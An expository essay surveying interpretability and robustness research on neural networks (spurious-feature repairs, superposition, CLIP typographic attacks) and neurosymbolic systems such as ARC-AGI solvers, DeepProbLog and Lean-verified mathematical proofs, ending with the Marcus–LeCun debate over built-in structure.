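Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly. The rules gave different answers only on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers could use each model's attention patterns on familiar inputs alone to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

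The researchers then disabled the parts of the network that produced these patterns and found that some of those parts had been working against the rule the patterns predicted. The patterns were a symptom of the rule, and could predict it without causing it, as a barometer predicts the weather. Prediction is easier because it doesn't require a correct account of the mechanism, but for the same reason, a successful prediction is weak evidence for such an account.

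Knowing the mechanism can still help. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer would be right. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model represents intermediate results for this task. Huang and colleagues recorded the model's activity there on a new question and inserted it while the model worked on familiar questions. If the model kept giving the answer it had given to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right.

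On familiar kinds of questions, this method worked about as well as relying on the model's own confidence, and it worked better when conditions changed, for example when prices were in lira instead of dollars. Across five tasks, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, which measures how often a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. But it works only if someone has already found the mechanism, and it judges answers one at a time, so it wouldn't have revealed in advance that lira signs cause trouble. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which favours using interpretability to test models, concedes that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge.

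### Removing a feature that misleads

Caruana could edit what his pneumonia model had learned about asthma because each input had its own graph. In a network, people first have to find the unwanted feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes SHIFT, a method that can help when a classifier relies on gender to guess people's professions from text. A person looks through the features that a sparse autoencoder has found, picks out those that respond to gender, such as one that detects feminine pronouns, and switches them off.

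The obvious alternative is to train the classifier on balanced data, in which gender doesn't predict profession. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this alternative as the yardstick in an automated version of the test:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced test data. If a repair raises accuracy from 60% to 78% and training on balanced data would have reached 90%, the score is 0.6. The formula uses training on balanced data as the ideal, so the repair is mainly of interest to people who don't have such data.

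Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs in just that situation. In one of their five datasets, a network had to recognise whether a person was smiling. They added a watermark that was dark in 98% of the smiling pictures and faint in 98% of the others. A network that looks only at the watermark gets 98% right on such data, but only 50% on a balanced test. Of the 800 training pictures, just 8 showed a smiling person with a faint watermark, and 8 showed the reverse. They tried five repairs:

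| Method | Uses an explanation of the network? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Yes | Removes the watermark's direction from the network's internal activity |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | Retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Yes | Adds pictures that expose the shortcut to the training data |
| Deep feature reweighting | No | Retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers from every group |
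| Group DRO | No | Retrains with more weight on the groups with the largest errors |

The methods that use explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It takes a picture, say of someone who isn't smiling, and changes it as little as possible until the network classifies it as "smiling". If only the watermark has changed, a teacher, who may be a human expert, labels the altered picture "not smiling", and it is added to the training data. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups has much less data to use here, only 32 pictures, with 8 from each of the four groups.

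Bender helped invent the winning method, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The small datasets also suited it. Delzer and Bender chose them partly because the two methods that don't use explanations already work well with hundreds of examples from the rare groups. Four of the five methods also require labels showing which group each picture belongs to, and the automatic tool for producing these labels worked poorly on complex features and very rare groups. The choice of settings was also unreliable, because only two pictures from each rare group were set aside for it.

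This repair changes the network by changing its training data, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their repainted pictures, but here the explanation helps find the shortcut.

### The side effects of a repair

People can fool CLIP, a system trained on captioned pictures, by putting text in an image. In an example from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), CLIP classifies a cat with the label "Goose" as a goose. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the attention heads that pass on information about written text and switches them off, which requires no retraining. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists simpler defences, including further training on artificial examples of the attack and adding a learned token before each category name.

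Switching off these heads is a drawback when CLIP has to read text, such as a sign. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) acknowledges this for its own version of the repair and leaves measuring the loss to future work. The heads it selects respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, so a different word or typeface probably won't get past the defence, but handwriting, heavily distorted letters or very faint text might. As with the patched versions of KataGo, new attacks are needed to find out how well the repair holds.

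A repair can also damage the network if the unwanted feature overlaps with useful ones. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a way to weaken a misleading feature by changing one weight. On one dataset, a small change improved accuracy for every class, but much larger changes eventually ruined the model. The method worked less well on photographs of faces, where the misleading features were more entangled with the others.

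Some reported gains are harder to interpret. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a way to keep only the parts of an image network's circuit that remain when the example pictures change slightly. For watches, the discarded parts responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the remaining parts responded to dials. On a set of difficult photographs, the resulting circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full network. But the method extracts a separate circuit for each concept, whereas the full network has to tell all the concepts apart, so the gap doesn't mean that discarding parts would fix the network.

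These repairs work best when someone can name the bad feature and it is fairly separate from the others. Knowing more about the network may not help when no one can name the feature. Basu and colleagues tried to correct a model's medical mistakes by adjusting its named concepts, but this worked no better than random adjustments.

### Features that people recognise

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence that robust networks are easier to understand in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They calculated how strongly a network's error depends on each pixel and displayed the result as an image. For adversarially trained networks, which learn from pictures altered to fool them, these images followed edges and other features that people use. They also made large changes to pictures to fool the networks. When the network was robust, the altered picture often looked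 to people like the wrong category the network chose.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that one can roughly reconstruct a picture from a robust network's internal activity. They describe robust training as putting a "human prior" on what a network learns. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks use predictive patterns people can't see, because adversarial training discourages networks from using those patterns.

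Recognisable features don't guarantee robustness, however. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) cites an experiment in which training against a weak attacker also produced recognisable images of what affected the error, but little or no robustness. This result counts against the idea behind the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. A recognisable image is also only a small part of an explanation. An image that follows the outline of a dog shows where the network is sensitive, but not how it decides the outline belongs to a dog. As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out, claims that robust networks resemble human vision rested mostly on such visualisations.

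### Superposition as a common cause

Superposition could explain why fragility and unreadability go together. Because the directions of concepts in superposition overlap, each concept slightly activates others. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with those of 100 other concepts. An ordinary picture contains perhaps three of these at full strength, which adds 0.15 to the signal for "cat". The network can ignore anything below 0.2. An attacker instead raises all 100 by just 0.1 each:

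$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

The network now detects a cat that isn't there. Many tiny changes add up, as they did for the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, though they hesitated to say how much this matters in real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed that adversarial training can, conversely, reduce superposition. It did so in networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them.

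In real image networks, Gorton and Lewis could only measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal pictures did in the last stage of the network. But nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes a network robust.

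*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the mechanism. When the researchers gave a simple artificial network as many dimensions as categories, the overlaps between features disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and the overlaps predicted their form. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

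Stevinson and colleagues also narrowed the last layer of vision transformers that sorted small pictures into ten categories. Fooling a network into classifying a truck as a car also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely, as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, but only 0.16 when it had ten, so the overlaps explain much less about attacks on a network that has enough dimensions for its categories. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

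In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop fragile features. In one test on an artificial dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, even where an ordinary network kept all 100. This links superposition to the invisible patterns of Ilyas and colleagues, but the strong signals were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and a dataset with a much smaller gap might not produce such a clean split.

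*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features image networks use before and after adversarial training. In small networks with hard tasks, the number fell by as much as 60%. In large networks with easy tasks, it rose, sometimes doubling. In a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. So having fewer features can't always explain why robust networks' features are recognisable. Gorton and Lewis's networks may have lost features because they had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories rather than CIFAR-10's ten.

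If superposition is a main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect that making a network more robust will reduce its performance, because superposition lets a network perform like a larger one. That would fit the finding that image networks lose accuracy when they are made robust.

### Readable but fragile, dependable but unexplained

Gao's bracket counter is easy to fool, even though it is easy to understand. Sparse training made its concepts much less tangled, which exposed the faulty method but didn't fix it. The weakness comes from taking an average, a problem unrelated to overlapping directions. A programmer would instead count opening brackets, subtract closing ones, skip comments and ignore the length of the list.

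Classifiers built from readable features have a similar problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares simple classifiers that use a language model's raw internal activity with ones that use features from a sparse autoencoder. It tests both on eight datasets that differ from the training data, for instance because the text is in another language or names cartoon characters instead of historical figures. The classifiers that used the autoencoder's features often generalised worse. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a training method that helps considerably, but classifiers that used the raw activity still did better.

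Dependable networks that nobody can explain are just as easy to find. KataGo beats nearly every human opponent at ordinary Go, and no one can say in full how it chooses its moves. A company that needs a network to close lists of fewer than 20 items can test it on thousands of such lists and use it without examining its circuits. But those tests don't show whether the network will fail on a list of 500 items, and examining the bracket counter's circuit did reveal that kind of risk.

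## Systems that combine networks with symbolic parts

Researchers call a system hybrid, or neurosymbolic, if it joins a learned network to explicit symbolic parts such as search, code or a proof checker. For example, a language model that loses count of brackets could write a short program to count them, however long the list. Researchers hope to combine the network's flexibility with the reliability and readability of the symbolic parts. How far they succeed depends on where the symbolic part sits. It can be a set of tools around the network, a step inside the network's own calculation, or a check that accepts or rejects the network's answers.

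### Around the network: writing and running code

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle has two to six pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles share a rule, so designers can't program the rules in advance, and that a few examples are too little data for ordinary training. The rules use only notions like movement, counting and sameness, which come from Spelke's work on core knowledge.

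*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a hybrid that solves most of the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Several agents running the same language model work separately, each writing and testing programs that might be the rule. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

Here is an invented puzzle with a single row of three cells, where a dash is an empty cell:

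| | First example: red, –, – | Second example: blue, blue, – | New row: red, blue, – |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | –, –, red | –, blue, blue | ? |
| Program A: shift every cell one place right | –, red, – | –, blue, blue | |
| Program B: push the colours to the right edge, in order | –, –, red | –, blue, blue | –, red, blue |
| Program C: reverse the row | –, –, red | –, blue, blue | –, blue, red |

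Running the programs eliminates A, because it gets the first example wrong. B and C both fit the examples but give different answers for the new row, like the two rules in the number puzzle. The agents have to choose between them using preferences that training has put into the model's weights. Anyone can read program C, but it doesn't show why the model chose it over B. If the refiner then changes the output, the submitted answer may not be what any of the programs computed.

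### Inside the network: adding handwritten digits

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning described hybrids as models with a "non-differentiable" symbolic part, meaning that error corrections can't pass back through it to the network. Marcus objected in Noema that symbols don't have to block corrections. He listed several other ways to combine symbols with networks, including translating rules into networks and extracting rules from them.

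DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues presented in 2018, illustrates his point. In its best-known demonstration, it receives pictures of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. A network reads each picture, and a logical rule does the addition. If $p_i$ is the probability that the first digit is $i$ and $q_j$ the probability that the second is $j$, then

$$P(\text{sum} = s) = \sum_{i+j=s} p_i\, q_j$$

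Suppose the pictures show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The rule turns these into 72% for a sum of 8, 18% for 9, 8% for 13 and 2% for 14, so the system answers 8. During training it needs only the correct sum, not labels for the individual digits, because the formula shows how changing each probability would change the answer.

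The system always adds correctly, but its network may misread the digits. Suppose 3s and 5s appeared only with each other in the training pictures. If the network read every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3, the system would still get all those sums right, but it would answer 10 when given two 3s. Its addition rule is readable, but the symbols in the rule don't mean what a reader would assume.

### After the network: checking a proof

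In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The 1991 conjecture holds that very intense focusing of waves can't last, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reported that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day.

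Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and results already established. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and rejects every attempted proof that 2 + 2 = 5. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator wrote the attempt. For local smoothing, the network had to supply the idea and thousands of details, and the kernel would have rejected the result if any step had been invalid.

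A check like this can make an unreliable source useful. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model before an earlier release on 6 October, which covered results on 372 of them. A 9% success rate is no great problem if a program can pick out the successes, but only 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean certificate. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

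The guarantee covers the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that however far one counts, there are still primes ahead that differ by 2:

$$\text{for every } n \text{ there is a } p > n \text{ such that } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}$$

Without "$> n$", the statement is trivial, because 3 and 5 satisfy it for every $n$. Lean would correctly accept the one-line proof, even if the file called it the twin prime conjecture. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns of this problem, using a statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis". The maintainers of Lean's mathematics library have checked its versions of several famous statements. For anything else, an expert has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote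 that nobody had yet done this for the 372.

Someone can also cheat by adding a false axiom to a Lean file or skipping a step with the command `sorry`, so a careful user has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and checks that there are none beyond the three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which checks the proof separately and confirms that it proves exactly the statement a person wrote in a trusted file. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sealed environment it runs in, and the person who wrote the statement.

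### A proof without an explanation

A checked proof doesn't reveal how the network found it. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for ten results in August 2026 the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model put the arguments into Lean only after that. Lean, the symbolic part, checked finished arguments and played no part in the search. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 results released in October came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Even a full record of those attempts would be the model's own account, which may not match the calculations that produced it.

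The proof itself can also remain obscure, even though every step can be inspected. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that apparently no human had understood "just about *any*" of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has long worked on the Unique Games Conjecture, compared the text of its proof to something written on psychedelics. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that another of the papers buried its main idea, and added, "Yes, there's a Lean proof. But that doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI seems to agree, since it described its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

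The argument that Lean checks may differ from the one people read. In December, OpenAI released six papers about spaces that are topologically four-dimensional spheres but have a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper and the Lean proof distinguish the spaces by different methods, and that the Lean theorem doesn't cover the claim that there are infinitely many. The refutation is secure, but anyone who wants to know whether the lead paper's method works still has to read the paper.

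### Marcus's programme and his claim of vindication

Marcus has wanted hybrids for decades, but he wants more from them than a checker or a calculator. In April 2026, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, returned to a programme for robust AI that he had laid out in 2020. It has four parts. Suppose a household robot watches someone put keys in a bag and carry the bag upstairs, and then has to say where the keys are:

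- **Hybrid architecture.** A network recognises the keys and the bag in the camera's pictures and passes them to a program as symbols.
- **Explicit knowledge.** The program has a stored rule that things in a container move with it.
- **Reasoning.** It combines this rule with what happened and concludes that the keys are upstairs.
- **Cognitive models.** It keeps a lasting record of what is where, and updates the record as things move.

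Marcus thinks the first part has already arrived. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. After its source code leaked, he found a 3,167-line file at its centre, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, and considered this classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. He had made a similar claim about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He also counts AlphaFold as neurosymbolic, but it is an awkward example because DeepMind removed much of the hand-designed machinery when it built AlphaFold 3.

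The branch points are weak evidence. Any large program, even a video player, is full of IF-THEN statements, so finding them in Claude Code doesn't show that they are what makes it good. Showing that would require a comparison that keeps either the model or the software around it the same.

The third version of Chollet's test allows such a comparison. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation runs each model with the same surrounding software, the "standard harness", but companies can also supply their own adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results from December:

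| Model | Standard harness | Company's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

So Marcus is right that the surrounding software matters a great deal. The model matters too, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, 31 points more than Gemini. The adapter that made the difference for GPT-6.2 let the model carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar gain for GPT-5.6 from keeping its earlier reasoning and condensing the record when it got long. These changes help a model remember its reasoning but supply no rules about the games, so they aren't the kind of software Marcus advocates.

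### Who built in what?

In Noema, Marcus distinguishes how a system arises from how it works once it exists, and writes that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that standard, a language model that runs code is a hybrid, and anyone who expected networks to replace symbols entirely was wrong. Marcus had already described deep learning as one tool among many in 2018, so his view isn't a recent retreat.

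But Marcus's debate with LeCun was about what designers have to build in. An empiricist can reply that the model learned what code to write and when to run it, and that the tools contain very little domain-specific knowledge. Marcus deserves some credit, because a Python interpreter handles variables and nested structures, which are on his list. But it has no built-in representations of objects, places or causes, and the same interpreter is used for every task. A moderate empiricist like Buckner could easily accept it.

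Networks have also done well without such tools. According to a description in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used no code, no internet and no Lean, and its training hadn't focused on the competition. A later model settled a well-known question about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proofs. Human mathematicians checked its work. These results are evidence against the view that a network needs a separate symbolic engine to reason, but not against using one to check the reasoning.

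Systems with more knowledge built in can also use less energy. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues used almost a hundred times less energy than the alternative. He admits that its designers built it for one purpose, and he would like a general system that can work out what each occasion requires. He also calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and "not a panacea".

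### A program with no network at all

AlexNot, a 2026 program by Case and Danger, shows what symbols can do alone. It looks for a program that compresses the puzzle's examples, which roughly means making this total as small as possible:

$$\text{length of the program} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}$$

In the invented row puzzle, shifting every cell is a short rule, but it would need a correction for the first example. Reversing the row needs no correction and is probably shorter to write than pushing the colours to the edge in order, so AlexNot would tend to rank it first. AlexNot finds candidates by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps promising ones. Hand-written pattern matchers based on core knowledge guide this search. The system also keeps several weighted answers instead of only the best, so a person could see that pushing the colours to the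 edge was still a candidate and why it ranked lower.

The scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little:

| System | Kind | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic only | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | Network only, according to Case and Danger | 24.03% | 2025 contest |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Combined | 31.53% | 2026 contest leaderboard |
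| Frieder's agents | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | 2026 public leaderboard |

Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score on the contest's private puzzles, 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. Case and Danger take their combined result as a sign that networks and symbols do better together than alone. That is plausible, though the change of puzzles makes the size of the gain uncertain.

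AlexNot uses only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at about $0.000035, so a thousand puzzles cost three or four cents. Frieder's agents needed four graphics chips for twelve hours. Their language model had learned from huge amounts of code what sort of program to try, while AlexNot relies on search and hand-written hints. The comparison favours learning over built-in knowledge as a source of ideas, even on a test that Chollet based on the core knowledge nativists emphasise. But it can't separate the contribution of each part, and Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices.

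The hints also suit this test, so AlexNot's score is a poor guide to what it could do on other tasks. Case and Danger have a second version that recovers differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. Rothschild noted that deep networks struggle to recover Newton's laws from data, so recovering equations may be a better use for a symbolic program. Case and Danger don't recommend going back to AI without networks.

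### LeCun's fixed objective

LeCun has moved some way towards built-in structure, though he hasn't adopted Marcus's symbols. In 2022 he and Browning wrote that deep learning researchers agree symbol manipulation is necessary for human-like AI, but argued that machines could learn it. LeCun's plan from the same year, as Marcus describes it in Noema, has six built-in modules, most of which training can adjust. Designers hard-wire one component, the "Intrinsic Cost", which measures the agent's discomfort and which training can't change. At his new company, LeCun is still working on a learned world model, the central part of this plan.

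To act, such an agent picks the action that its world model predicts will cost least. Suppose a robot carries a tray across a room and its designers have fixed the cost as

$$\text{cost} = 10 \times \text{chance of a collision} + \text{time in seconds}$$

Going fast takes 5 seconds with a 20% chance of a collision, for a cost of 7. Going slowly takes 6.5 seconds with a 1% chance, for a cost of 6.6, so the robot should go slowly. If the world model wrongly puts the risk of going fast at 5%, the estimated cost drops to 5.5 and the robot goes fast. The designers can read the formula and be sure that training won't change it, but they can't be sure what the robot will do, because that also depends on predictions from a network nobody can fully explain.

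LeCun had said that nothing on Marcus's list needed to be innate, but a fixed cost function with machinery for minimising it comes close to one item, weighing costs against benefits. His position changed less than this suggests, since he already wanted an innate reward in 2018. Marcus asks why anyone who builds in so much would leave out symbols. LeCun could reasonably answer that machines can learn how the world works from data, and that networks have learned to bind variables this way, but that no amount of data determines what goals a machine should have.

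### Three additions to a hospital's network

A hospital that uses a network to recommend which pneumonia patients to treat at home could add a symbolic part in any of the three places.

A hybrid system could let a neural network call a calculator to work out drug doses. The arithmetic will be right, and a doctor can check every step. But the inputs come from the network, and if it enters the wrong weight for the patient, the dose will be wrong even though the calculation is correct. The search in the Go program KataGo failed in the same way when its network misjudged rings of stones.

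A system that combines a neural network with symbolic parts could place medical rules between the part of the network that reads a chest scan and the part that makes the recommendation. Doctors could then read how the system gets from "fluid in both lungs" to "admit". They would still need to test whether the network reports fluid when there is fluid, because a misread scan could lead to a wrong recommendation even if the rules are correct.

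Or the hospital could add a final rule that blocks any recommendation to send home a patient whose record lists asthma. This rule works however badly the network performs, and it would have prevented the harm that Caruana's team feared. But it protects only patients whose asthma is in the record, and it doesn't cover chest pain or heart disease, which had produced the same misleading pattern, unless someone adds them. The hospital would like a proof that every patient it sends home will be safe there, but nobody can state that as a theorem for a checker, because a patient's safety doesn't follow from definitions and axioms.
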